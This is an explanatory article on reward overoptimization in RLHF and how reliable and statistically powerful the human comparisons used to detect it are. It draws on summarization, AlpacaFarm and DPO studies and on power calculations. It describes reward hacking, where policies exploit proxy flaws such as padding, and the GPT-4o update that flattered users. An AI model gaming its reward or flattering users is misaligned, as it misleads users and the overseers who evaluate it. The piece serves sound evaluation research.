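# How reliable are the human judgments used to confirm that reward overoptimization was avoided?

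## Overoptimization and the human check on it

Developers have long tuned language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would pick, and developers then train the language model to score well with that second model. The method is appealing because choosing between two answers is far easier than writing a good one. Its known weakness is reward overoptimization, which happens when training pushes so hard toward the predicted score that the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

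Researchers have proposed many ways to prevent reward overoptimization, and the evidence that a method worked often comes from another round of people comparing pairs of answers. The reliability of their judgments therefore matters, including how often two people agree and how small a difference a panel can detect.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes an early and unusually well documented version of the pipeline. The team at OpenAI wanted short summaries of Reddit posts. Hired labelers read a post and two summaries, then chose the better one, and the team collected about 65,000 of these choices.

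The team then trained a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number r for each summary. Training adjusts the numbers until the gap between two of them predicts the labelers' choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When the two scores are equal, the model predicts an even split, and when A's score is 2 higher, it predicts that A wins about 88% of the time. This way of turning score differences into probabilities is called the Bradley-Terry model. A single score represents everything that influenced the labelers. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that this includes tone, length, taste and even the interface they used. Such a model is usually called a proxy reward model because its score is only a stand-in for what people want.

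In the last step, Stiennon and colleagues trained the summarizer, called the policy. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. They subtracted from the score a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, partly to keep it producing summaries like those the reward model was trained on.

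Best-of-n is a simpler method that doesn't change the policy. It draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n selects more strongly for that score.

### Why the score can rise while quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use "overoptimization" to mean optimizing so hard against an imperfect reward that true quality falls. They treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

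An invented summarizer shows the mechanism. It writes three kinds of summary:

- Bare summaries make up 60% of its output and deserve 5 out of 10.
- Full summaries make up 38% and deserve 8.
- Padded summaries, which repeat the main point and add filler, make up 2% and deserve 3.

The reward model scores the first two kinds correctly. It gives padded summaries a 9, because in its training data longer summaries usually covered more of the post. Best-of-n selection then gives these averages:

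| n | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| 16 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| 64 | 8.7 | 4.4 |

With four draws, selection mostly replaces bare summaries with full ones, and both columns rise. With 64 draws, a padded summary appears nearly three-quarters of the time and is selected whenever it appears. Checking the reward model on ordinary pairs would have revealed very little, because only about 4 in 100 pairs include a padded summary. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three answers, in which the worst answer ranks first by 0.64 to 0.62.

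True quality generally falls under optimization only when the reward model's errors favor particular answers that optimization can then find, as with the padding. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model scoring every answer two points too high would still rank the answers correctly, so selection would do no harm. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to true quality plus independent random noise. If quality and noise follow bell curves with the same spread, half of any apparent gain is real and half is luck, but true quality still rises with the score.

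Padding is a realistic example of a flaw. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model ranked the improved version higher only about two times in three, while other people preferred it about three times in four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists verbosity among the strategies that make proxy and true reward diverge. Several teams, Stiennon and colleagues among the first, have measured the resulting rise and fall of output quality in real systems.

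### Two jobs for the same kind of judgment

This process uses human judgments twice. First, people's choices serve as training labels for the reward model. After training, people make new comparisons, or confirming judgments, meant to show whether quality rose or fell. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a high reward-model score is not enough, so developers must also test the finished system on held-out human judgments, along with other checks.

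How much the second round of human judgments can catch depends on where the flaw came from. In the invented example, the labelers may never have liked padding, and the reward model may have learned to reward length only because good summaries tended to be long. In that case, new labelers will dislike the padded summaries and the evaluation will expose the problem. But if the original labelers skimmed and mistook length for thoroughness, the reward model learned their habit accurately. New labelers with the same habit will then approve of the padded summaries, because the policy was trained to produce what such labelers approve of.

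The summarization project's reward model favored longer summaries more than people did, an error that new judges can catch. But the labelers who made the final comparisons also favored longer summaries. A statistical correction for length lowered the policy's win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. Some of those 5 points may not be error, since a longer summary can cover more.

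In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors in model answers and compared the results with their own careful marking. The crowdworkers missed errors, and missed more of them when the answer sounded assertive. Training on labels from such a crowd would reward a model for sounding sure of itself, and if the same crowd then checked the model, they would count the change as an improvement.

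In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favor agreeable answers, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before launch, the company tried the model on a small group of users and looked at, among other things, their thumbs and their side-by-side preferences. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway and began rolling it back within days. OpenAI suspects that several changes combined to cause the problem, so this was not a clean experiment. Still, the user test shared the reward signal's tendency to favor agreeable answers, and it missed the problem.

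### Win rate, agreement and kappa

Evaluators usually report the human check as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's answer, with ties counting half. The preference margin is the win rate minus 50%, so a 55% win rate is a margin of 5 percentage points. A margin of zero means raters showed no preference overall.

Neither number measures how consistent the raters were. To measure consistency, evaluators give some pairs to two people and compute the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which both choose the same answer. Labelers in the summarization project agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training labels and 73% of the time on the final evaluations.

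That sounds respectable, but two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, give the general form:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Zero means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two raters judge the same 200 pairs, with the answers placed left and right at random:

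| | Rater 2 picks left | Rater 2 picks right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks left | 73 | 27 | 100 |
| Rater 1 picks right | 27 | 73 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The raters agree on 146 pairs, or 73%. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.23 / 0.50 = 0.46, which means their agreement is a bit less than halfway between chance and perfect.

Kappa also depends on how chance agreement is defined, and Vanbelle and colleagues set out three definitions. The most familiar version, Cohen's kappa, calculates it from how often each rater picks each option. For example, two raters might again agree on 73% of pairs, but with their choices recorded by model instead of by side, and each might pick the new model 70% of the time. If they picked at that rate without reading anything, they would agree on 58% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so kappa drops to 0.36. A kappa reported without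 its definition of chance is hard to compare with other results.

We can roughly estimate rater accuracy from agreement. If every pair has a truly better answer and each rater independently picks it with probability p, two raters agree, by both being right or both being wrong, with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73% then implies that p is about 0.84. Errors at this rate multiply every true margin by 2p − 1, or about 0.68, so a true margin of 5 points shows up as 3.4. The independence assumption is generous, because if the same trick fools both raters, they will agree more often and be right less often.

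### Error, bias and taste

Raters disagree for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Some disagreement is random error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a rater who had scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Such errors pull a win rate toward 50%. Collecting more judgments makes the win rate steadier, since independent errors average out, but doesn't undo this shift toward 50%.

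Collecting more judgments does not reduce systematic bias. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and raters choose the longer answer 55% of the time. That model will have a win rate of 55% instead of 50%, and ten thousand more comparisons will only estimate the wrong figure more precisely. Inconsistency among raters can also come with bias. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters scored content about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent ones.

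Raters can also disagree without any of them making a mistake. Stiennon and colleagues describe two summaries of a post about wedding-dress shopping. One covered more of the post but contained an inaccuracy, while the other was accurate but missed the gist. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second, which may only show that people weigh accuracy against coverage differently. Experts can disagree for similar reasons. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports poor agreement among three expert raters in mental health and traces it to principled differences between clinical frameworks. When raters' preferences differ, the win rate depends on which raters are chosen.

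Measurement theory divides these problems into reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it [corresponds to what it is supposed to measure](S10). Random error reduces reliability, while systematic error reduces validity.

 

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) pairs random error with reliability and systematic error with validity, and the definition of validity used here comes from *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022). Two raters who always choose the longer answer are perfectly reliable, with 100% agreement and a kappa of 1, but they may be measuring only length. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a rater takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and applies that reading consistently, so repeating the questions would never reveal the difference between the two meanings.

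This limits what an agreement figure can prove, and so does the choice of answers on which the raters were checked. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat annotators and their guidelines as parts of a measuring instrument, and argue that researchers must re-examine its validity in each new context. Optimization creates a new context, so raters who did well on ordinary summaries, where padding was rare, have not shown that they can judge a policy that pads most of the time.

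### A claim about a difference

A claim that a method avoided overoptimization is a claim about a difference in quality, and it matters a great deal which difference is measured. At n = 16, the invented summarizer's quality has already fallen from 7.2 to 6.6, but its true win rate against the starting model, which averages 6.1, is still about 59%. An evaluator who ran only that comparison would correctly report an improvement and could easily miss that selection had gone too far.

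The decline should appear when n = 16 is compared with n = 4, where n = 16 has a true win rate of about 45%. Raters who identify the better summary 84% of the time, and choose at random when the two are equally good, would produce a measured rate of about 46%, even if none of them favored padding. A panel too small to distinguish 46% from 50% would find no significant decline, which readers could easily mistake for evidence that no decline occurred.

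Gao and colleagues faced this difficulty when planning their experiments. They wrote that estimating preference probabilities accurately takes many human labels, especially when effects are small, so they used a model in place of human judges. Anyone who keeps the human judges has to show that the panel's noise floor, the smallest true margin it can reliably tell from zero, is below the difference in question.

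## How overoptimization has been measured, and by whom

An experiment on overoptimization needs two scores for the same answers. Researchers optimize a policy increasingly strongly for a proxy reward model's score, and at each step a second judge rates the answers. At first the second judge was a group of paid labelers. Later researchers have often used another model, which is cheaper and more consistent but doesn't directly measure what people would think of the answers.

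### Paid labelers

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarization policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different weight on the KL penalty that kept the policy near its starting point. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts.

Under light optimization, the labelers liked the summaries more. As optimization continued, their preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually policies with higher reward model scores produced summaries people liked less. At a KL divergence of about 250, the policy's summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" The word "postponees" also appears in its summary of a post about a work computer.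 The researchers noted that these summaries still gave the rough gist of the post.

A small panel is enough to reject summaries like that. Finding the point where quality stops rising is much harder, and depends on having enough judgments. Stiennon and colleagues don't report how many judgments each point on their curve is based on. Their error bars show one standard error, a range that should contain the true value about two times in three.

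The nearest published counts come from the training data for the team's next reward model. That data included comparisons between reference summaries and three policies trained against the early reward model:

| KL divergence of policy | Comparisons with reference summaries | Standard error of a win rate near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 981 | 1.6 points |
| 9.4 | 215 | 3.4 points |
| 19.0 | 208 | 3.5 points |

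The last column is calculated from the rule that a win rate near 50% from n independent judgments has a standard error of √(0.25/n). If the points on the curve are based on similar numbers of judgments, the difference between the second and third policies' win rates has a standard error of nearly 5 points. Labelers could then reliably rank the two only if their win rates were about 10 points apart. The project's two final policies had KL divergences of 14 and 18, so the team had to choose a stopping point in roughly this region. The human curve is strong evidence that summaries eventually get much worse, but weaker evidence about where the decline begins.

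Stiennon and colleagues also asked labelers to judge summaries chosen by best-of-n sampling, with n as high as 2,048. They selected summaries using their reward models and also using ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference. Selecting for ROUGE stopped helping sooner, and at a substantially lower preference rate, than selecting for any of the learned reward models. The human judgments were useful here because the differences between targets were large.

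### A reward model as the judge

Gao and colleagues wanted to vary the size of the proxy, the amount of training data and the method of optimization, and to fit equations to the results. To reduce the number of human labels they needed, they judged quality with a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They defined its score as true quality for the experiment.

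The gold model first labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team held back a tenth of them for testing. The team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimized policies against those proxies. The gold model then scored the policies' answers.

The equations use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point. For best-of-n, the average gold score R follows

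R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Scores are scaled so that the starting policy scores zero and one unit is one standard deviation of gold scores. In both equations, α represents the gain from optimizing and β the loss that eventually overtakes it. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to the proxy's failures on answers unlike those it was trained on. They found that β decreased smoothly as the proxy model got larger.

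For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and disappears at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The coefficients differ between the two methods, so KL divergence alone isn't enough to compare them. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

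An example with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, shows how flat the top of the best-of-n curve can be. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so n determines everything else:

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

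Between n = 150 and n = 1,000, the gold score falls by about 0.05. If the scores of both policies follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one, a judge who always chose the higher-scoring answer would prefer best-of-150 to best-of-1,000 about 51% of the time. Human error would bring the measured rate closer to 50%. This is the small effect size that Gao and colleagues meant. Even the drop from n = 150 to n = 60,000 would give a win rate of only about 59%.

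Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n equation using data up to n = 1,000, before they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The equation predicted the gold scores in that larger range well. They are less sure of the reinforcement learning equation near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

They used the same design to test a common safeguard, the KL penalty. Adding the penalty raised the proxy score a policy could reach at a given KL divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect resembled stopping training early. They caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. A small human panel would have struggled to support this finding, because small panels often miss real improvements.

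### What a perfectly consistent judge leaves out

The gold model is deterministic and always labels the higher-scoring of two answers as better, however narrow the gap. Gao and colleagues tried drawing the training labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but this made the results noisier, so they kept the deterministic labels.

Overoptimization can occur even when raters are consistent. The proxies learned from labels that had no errors by the experiment's own definition of quality, and the gold score still rose and then fell. A proxy trained on a limited number of comparisons will have flaws that optimization can exploit, and hiring more careful labelers would not remove all of them.

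The experiment can't show whether people would have noticed the decline. The gold model can score as many answers as the computing budget allows, without fatigue. A clear drop in its average score may correspond to a win rate that no affordable panel of human raters could distinguish from 50%.

The experiment also doesn't establish that people would agree with the gold model's scores. A gold model imitates human raters imperfectly, and the imitation may be poor on the unusual answers that optimization produces. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, including cases where labelers choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another, and their proxies and gold model all used the GPT-3 architecture. If the models shared a flaw, a policy could exploit it without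 lowering its gold score, and the measured decline in quality would be smaller than the decline people would see.

### People and simulated people side by side

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran versions of the same experiment with human and simulated judges. The Stanford team started with a 7-billion-parameter language model that it had trained to follow instructions, then improved it in three ways: reinforcement learning, best-of-n, and fine-tuning on the answers that best-of-n selected.

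In the human version, crowdworkers supplied the training preferences and judged the results. The main simulated version replaced them with 13 annotators built by giving several OpenAI models different instructions and examples. The researchers randomly flipped 25% of these annotators' training labels to imitate human inconsistency. In a third version, GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt did all the judging. In all three versions, the win rate was how often a model's answers were preferred to those of OpenAI's Davinci003.

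With crowdworkers and with the 13 simulated annotators, win rates rose and then fell as optimization continued, but with the single GPT-4 prompt they kept rising. With that prompt, best-of-1,024 appeared much better than reinforcement learning, while with crowdworkers reinforcement learning had the higher win rate, by about 4 points. The GPT-4 prompt agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did, so its agreement rate did not indicate that the results of the whole experiment would differ.

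The human results have clearer error figures than the summarization curve. The best policy trained by reinforcement learning had a win rate of 55.1% and the starting model had 44.3%, each plus or minus 1.7 points. That is almost exactly the standard error that one judgment for each of the 805 evaluation instructions would give. The reported cost is also consistent with one judgment per instruction. The team paid $0.25 per pair, or about $201 for 805 pairs, and reports a total cost of $242 per model evaluated. The remaining $41 could be platform fees.

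An improvement of nearly 11 points is well beyond that error. A decline from the peak is harder to establish, because the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 2.4 points if their errors are independent. The team's plotted curves show a decline, but its reported human win rates for best-of-16 and best-of-1,024, 51% and 50.7%, are too close to establish one.

Answer length also makes the human win-rate curve for reinforcement learning harder to interpret. The win rate peaked after 40 to 80 training steps. The policy's average answer length fell from 683 characters at step 40 to 624 at step 80 and 496 at step 200. Since the crowdworkers chose the longer of two answers 62% of the time, part of the later fall in win rate may reflect shorter answers rather than worse ones.

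The simulated judges ranked the methods and existing models that the team compared in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. They were worse at measuring how much a particular policy had improved. According to the simulated judges, reinforcement learning on simulated preferences raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. But when crowdworkers judged the best policy trained this way, it won 43% of comparisons, against 44% for the starting model.

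### Noise in the training labels and noise in the check

Dubois and colleagues then tested which part of their simulation caused the overoptimization. They trained reward models on labels with 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the preferences flipped, and used each model for best-of-n sampling. The smallest flip rate at which the win rate eventually fell as n grew was 25%. Using 13 simulated annotators instead of one mattered much less. Without added flips, the win rate didn't decline with either the single GPT-4 prompt or the pool of 13.

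Flips weaken the evidence in each label. If annotators would choose answer A over answer B 80% of the time, flipping a quarter of their choices reduces that to 65%. A reward model trained on the same number of labels then estimates their preferences with larger errors, and best-of-n with a large n is good at finding answers that the model scores too high because of those errors.

The 25% figure is not a general threshold. Gao and colleagues found overoptimization without flipping any labels, using smaller proxy models and much larger values of n. In AlpacaFarm, the decline at lower flip rates may lie beyond the largest n the team tried. Even without flips, a single simulated annotation differed from the majority of three others 26% of the time. With flips, the rate rose to 43%, so the version that reproduced overoptimization was noisier than the crowdworkers it imitated, whose rate was 35%.

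The experiment also doesn't show how much noise a human check can tolerate, because the researchers flipped only the training labels, not the simulated judgments used to measure the final win rates. Dubois and colleagues explain that uniform noise in the evaluation would not change how the models rank. That is true of the average over an unlimited number of judgments, but a real panel gives a limited number, so noise could still change the ranking.

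Reversed judgments in the human check would shrink preference margins, as ordinary rater errors do. Reversing 25% of judgments at random halves every margin. A policy whose win rate falls from 46% to 40% as optimization continues would appear to fall from 48% to 45%. The win rate would still peak at the same point, but the drop would be 3 points instead of 6, and the panel would need about four times as many judgments to detect it with the same confidence.

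Noise in the training labels makes overoptimization more likely, and noise in the confirming judgments makes it harder to see. The 17.5% result does not show that a panel with that error rate is safe to rely on. A project that uses the same inconsistent raters for both jobs gets a weaker reward model and a weaker check on it.

### GPT-4 as the judge

Some newer training methods have no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best known, trains the policy directly to make the preferred answer in each training pair more likely. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether overoptimization occurs anyway.

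They returned to the Reddit summarization data and trained policies with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They used three model sizes, from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, and seven settings of the parameter that controls how far a policy moves from its starting point. They then used GPT-4 as an LLM judge, a language model replacing a human rater, to compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

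With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The smallest models' win rates began to fall almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Policies with a looser KL constraint often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning equation to these curves, using GPT-4's win rate in place of the gold score. The equation had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n equation, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall but don't establish which equation describes it.

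Rafailov and colleagues also looked for a warning sign inside the training process. A policy trained by one of these methods contains an implicit reward model, and researchers can test how often it picks the preferred answer in a pair. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had almost no relationship with the win rate, and neither did the training loss, the quantity that training is supposed to reduce. A developer using these methods can't rely on either measure to decide when to stop, and so depends more on the outside judge.

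How far to trust GPT-4 as a judge depends on the claim. Paid labelers saw a rise and fall on the same kind of summaries in 2020, so there is little reason to doubt that a decline happens. The position of the peak and the size of the drop are less certain because they were measured by GPT-4's preferences. In AlpacaFarm, crowdworkers saw a decline that did not appear in the judgments from a single GPT-4 prompt. However, the two experiments used GPT-4 differently. The AlpacaFarm prompt also supplied the training labels, and the decline may not have appeared because those labels were unusually easy for a reward model to learn.

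The cost of human judgments would not have been prohibitive. At AlpacaFarm's price of $242 for 805 judgments, checking all 63 final policies (three methods, three sizes and seven settings) would have cost about $15,000. That excludes the checkpoints that the team also tested partway through training.

### Two examples from 2026

Recent experiments have used larger gold models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and generated 600 answers to each. Their gold model, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, labeled up to 300,000 pairs of these answers, and they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels.

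Their theory models each answer's true quality as a random draw from a bell curve. The achievable gain then grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Moving further from the starting policy helps until K reaches about log M, after which the data can't support any more improvement. Extra data helps slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 17%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the measured gains.

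Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy training labels, as in AlpacaFarm. In their theory, noise changes the size of the gain but not how it depends on M and K, and the formula still fit in the experiments. They call the noisy labeling a real-world annotation setup, although the annotator is a reward model. Crowdworkers at AlpacaFarm's rate would have charged $75,000 for the 300,000 training labels alone.

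Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a method for reducing overoptimization, and they too measure success with a reward model kept out of training. They define true quality as the combined preferences of a population of users who may value the same answer differently, but their main result is a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for the best existing method they report. We cannot convert that 0.16 difference into a preference margin among those users without a human comparison.

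Neither 2026 paper uses people to measure true quality. Two papers are too few to estimate how often recent research does.

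## How small a gain a human panel can detect

Adding a human comparison to experiments like these would help only if the panel were large enough to detect the difference. The number of judgments needed depends mostly on the size of that difference and grows quickly as the difference shrinks.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a panel makes n independent comparisons between two equally good models, with no ties. The measured win rate will be near 50%, with a standard error of 0.5/√n. Evaluators conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, which means the win rate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%.

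Now suppose one model is truly better, by a margin δ. If δ equaled 1.96 standard errors, random error would push the measured margin below the threshold about half the time. To clear the threshold 90% of the time, the true margin must be another 1.28 standard errors larger:

δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n

Solving for n gives the number of judgments:

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

The 90% figure is the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference. By the same formula, the noise floor of a panel with n judgments is about 1.62/√n. With 300 judgments it is 9.4 points, and with 1,000 it is 5.1 points.

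| True margin | Win rate | Judgments needed | Cost at $0.25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 60% | 263 | $66 |
| 5 points | 55% | 1,050 | $263 |
| 3 points | 53% | 2,920 | $730 |
| 1 point | 51% | 26,300 | $6,575 |

The price is what AlpacaFarm paid crowdworkers per pair. Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments.

These figures assume that raters compare the two models' answers directly. Many experiments on overoptimization instead compare each policy with a fixed set of reference answers, then subtract one win rate from the other. Both win rates have sampling error, so detecting a 5-point difference between them takes about 2,100 judgments per policy, or 4,200 in total. If the policies and the reference are all of similar quality, the margin in a direct comparison would also be nearly 5 points, and detecting it would take only 1,050 judgments. A team that wants to know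 whether quality fell between two checkpoints should therefore have raters compare their answers side by side.

Small panels also exaggerate the differences they do find. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65% of people prefer system B. With 100 people, more than 80% of experiments detect the preference, but with 25 people only about 30% do. In the smaller experiment, a result in B's favor is significant only if at least 18 of the 25 people (72%) choose B, so every such result overstates the true preference of 65%. Card and colleagues concluded that the most typical design for human rating studies was too small to detect the modest differences researchers often study.

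### Near-ties on Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied this formula to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. Lee examined 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each, not counting ties. The median margin was 32 points, which a panel can detect with about 26 judgments. But six of the 34 pairs had margins of 10 points or less. The median among those six was 7.2 points, which takes about 506 judgments to detect.

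Checks for overoptimization probably resemble those six pairs more than the other 28, because two checkpoints from one training run share most of their training. Arena visitors compare separate models, some much stronger than others.

In a hypothetical example from Lee, a pilot study of 50 judgments gives a 56% win rate, so the full study needs about 731 judgments, more than the 500 or fewer that Lee treats as typical for an Arena pair. The arithmetic is right, but 50 judgments are a weak basis for planning, because the pilot's 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 70%. The full study would need 66 judgments if the true win rate were 70%, and 26,300 if it were 51%. It is safer to decide in advance the smallest decline that would matter, and then choose a panel large enough to detect it.

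Closely matched models are still hard to rank on Arena. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 snapshot of the mathematics leaderboard in which the votes were compatible with the top-ranked model holding any rank from 1 to 29.

Lee argues that carefully chosen prompts make differences easier to detect, based on evidence from MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of structured tasks. For the same pairs of models, the variance in win rates across prompts was about 1.5 times as high on Arena as on MT-Bench. But the margins weren't larger on MT-Bench, where the median was 28.5 points, compared with 32.1 on Arena. Three of the 15 MT-Bench pairs (20%) were near-ties, with a median margin of 3.7 points, which takes about 1,880 judgments to detect. With so few pairs, neither difference between MT-Bench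 and Arena is reliable.

The variance comparison is also uneven. Almost every Arena vote on a given pair of models concerned a different prompt, so random disagreement between voters is counted as variation between prompts. On MT-Bench, several people judged the same prompt, so Lee could separate the two.

Choosing which prompts to judge can still help a great deal when a decline is concentrated in a few of them. Suppose overoptimization does no harm on 80% of prompts but causes a 25-point drop on the rest. The average drop is 5 points, which takes 1,050 judgments to detect. Detecting the 25-point drop would take only 42 judgments if the panel saw just the affected prompts. The team would have to identify those prompts from separate data, and the result would apply only to them.

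Lee tested a version of this idea that uses some judgments to find informative prompts and collects the rest on those prompts. In replays of existing votes, it gave no average benefit on Arena and raised average power on MT-Bench only from 6.7% to 8.1%. Lee also proved that when differences are spread thinly across many kinds of prompt, no way of allocating judgments does much better than sampling each kind in proportion to how common it is.

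### Mistakes by raters

In the calculations above, δ is the margin an unlimited number of judgments would show, which rater mistakes make smaller than the true difference in quality. To see by how much, suppose again that each pair has one truly better answer, which each rater independently identifies with probability p. If a model is truly better on a share θ of pairs, it wins a judgment either when it is better and the rater is right, or when it is worse and the rater is wrong:

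measured win rate = pθ + (1 − p)(1 − θ)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

measured margin = (2p − 1) × true margin

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of this equation, in which the judge's accuracy can depend on which model is better.

Evaluators rarely know p, but they can estimate it from the agreement rate A. The earlier relation A = p² + (1 − p)² rearranges to 2p − 1 = √(2A − 1). Mistakes therefore shrink the measured margin to √(2A − 1) times the true margin and multiply the number of judgments needed by 1/(2A − 1).

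| Agreement rate | Share of true margin that remains | Judgments needed for a true 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1,050 |
| 90% | 89% | 1,310 |
| 80% | 77% | 1,750 |
| 73% | 68% | 2,280 |
| 65% | 55% | 3,500 |

At 73% agreement, the rate in the summarization project's final evaluations, the panel needs about 2.2 times as many judgments. The table understates how many judgments are needed if a team measured agreement on easy pairs, because raters are likely to make more mistakes when two answers are close.

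Asking several people about each pair reduces the number of pairs needed but increases the total number of judgments. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three raters is right 93% of the time, compared with 84% for one rater. Detecting a true 5-point margin takes about 1,400 pairs and 4,250 judgments with three raters per pair, compared with 2,280 pairs and as many judgments with one. If prompts are cheap, the money is better spent on new pairs, although the team still needs some repeated pairs to estimate A. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary* (2024) offers a simulation method for choosing the number of items and ratings per item together.

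The formula counts every disagreement as a reader's mistake, so it fails when readers have different tastes. Suppose that on every pair, 55% of readers prefer the new model's answer and 45% the old model's, all for good reasons. Two readers will agree 50.5% of the time. The formula converts the measured margin of 5 points above 50% into a "true" margin of 50 points, as if the new model were better on every pair.

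That is correct in the sense that a majority prefers the new answer every time. But 45% of readers still prefer the old one, and the original 55% win rate described readers' preferences accurately. Members of most panels probably disagree partly because of mistakes and partly because of taste, and the agreement rate alone can't separate the two. The formula gives the largest correction that independent mistakes could justify.

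The correction belongs in plans that start from a difference in true quality, such as a gap between two gold scores. Applying it to Lee's margins would count voters' mistakes twice, because those margins come from real voters and the mistakes have already reduced them. The example with a 56% win rate therefore needs 731 judgments, not 2.2 times as many. Correcting a finished result doesn't strengthen the evidence, because dividing a measured margin of 5 points by 0.68 raises it to 7.4 points but increases the standard error by the same factor.

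### Judgments from the same rater

A rater who dislikes bullet points may vote against a model that uses them again and again. Fifty judgments from that person carry less information about readers in general than one judgment each from 50 people. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same rater. Dividing the total number of judgments by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent judgments.

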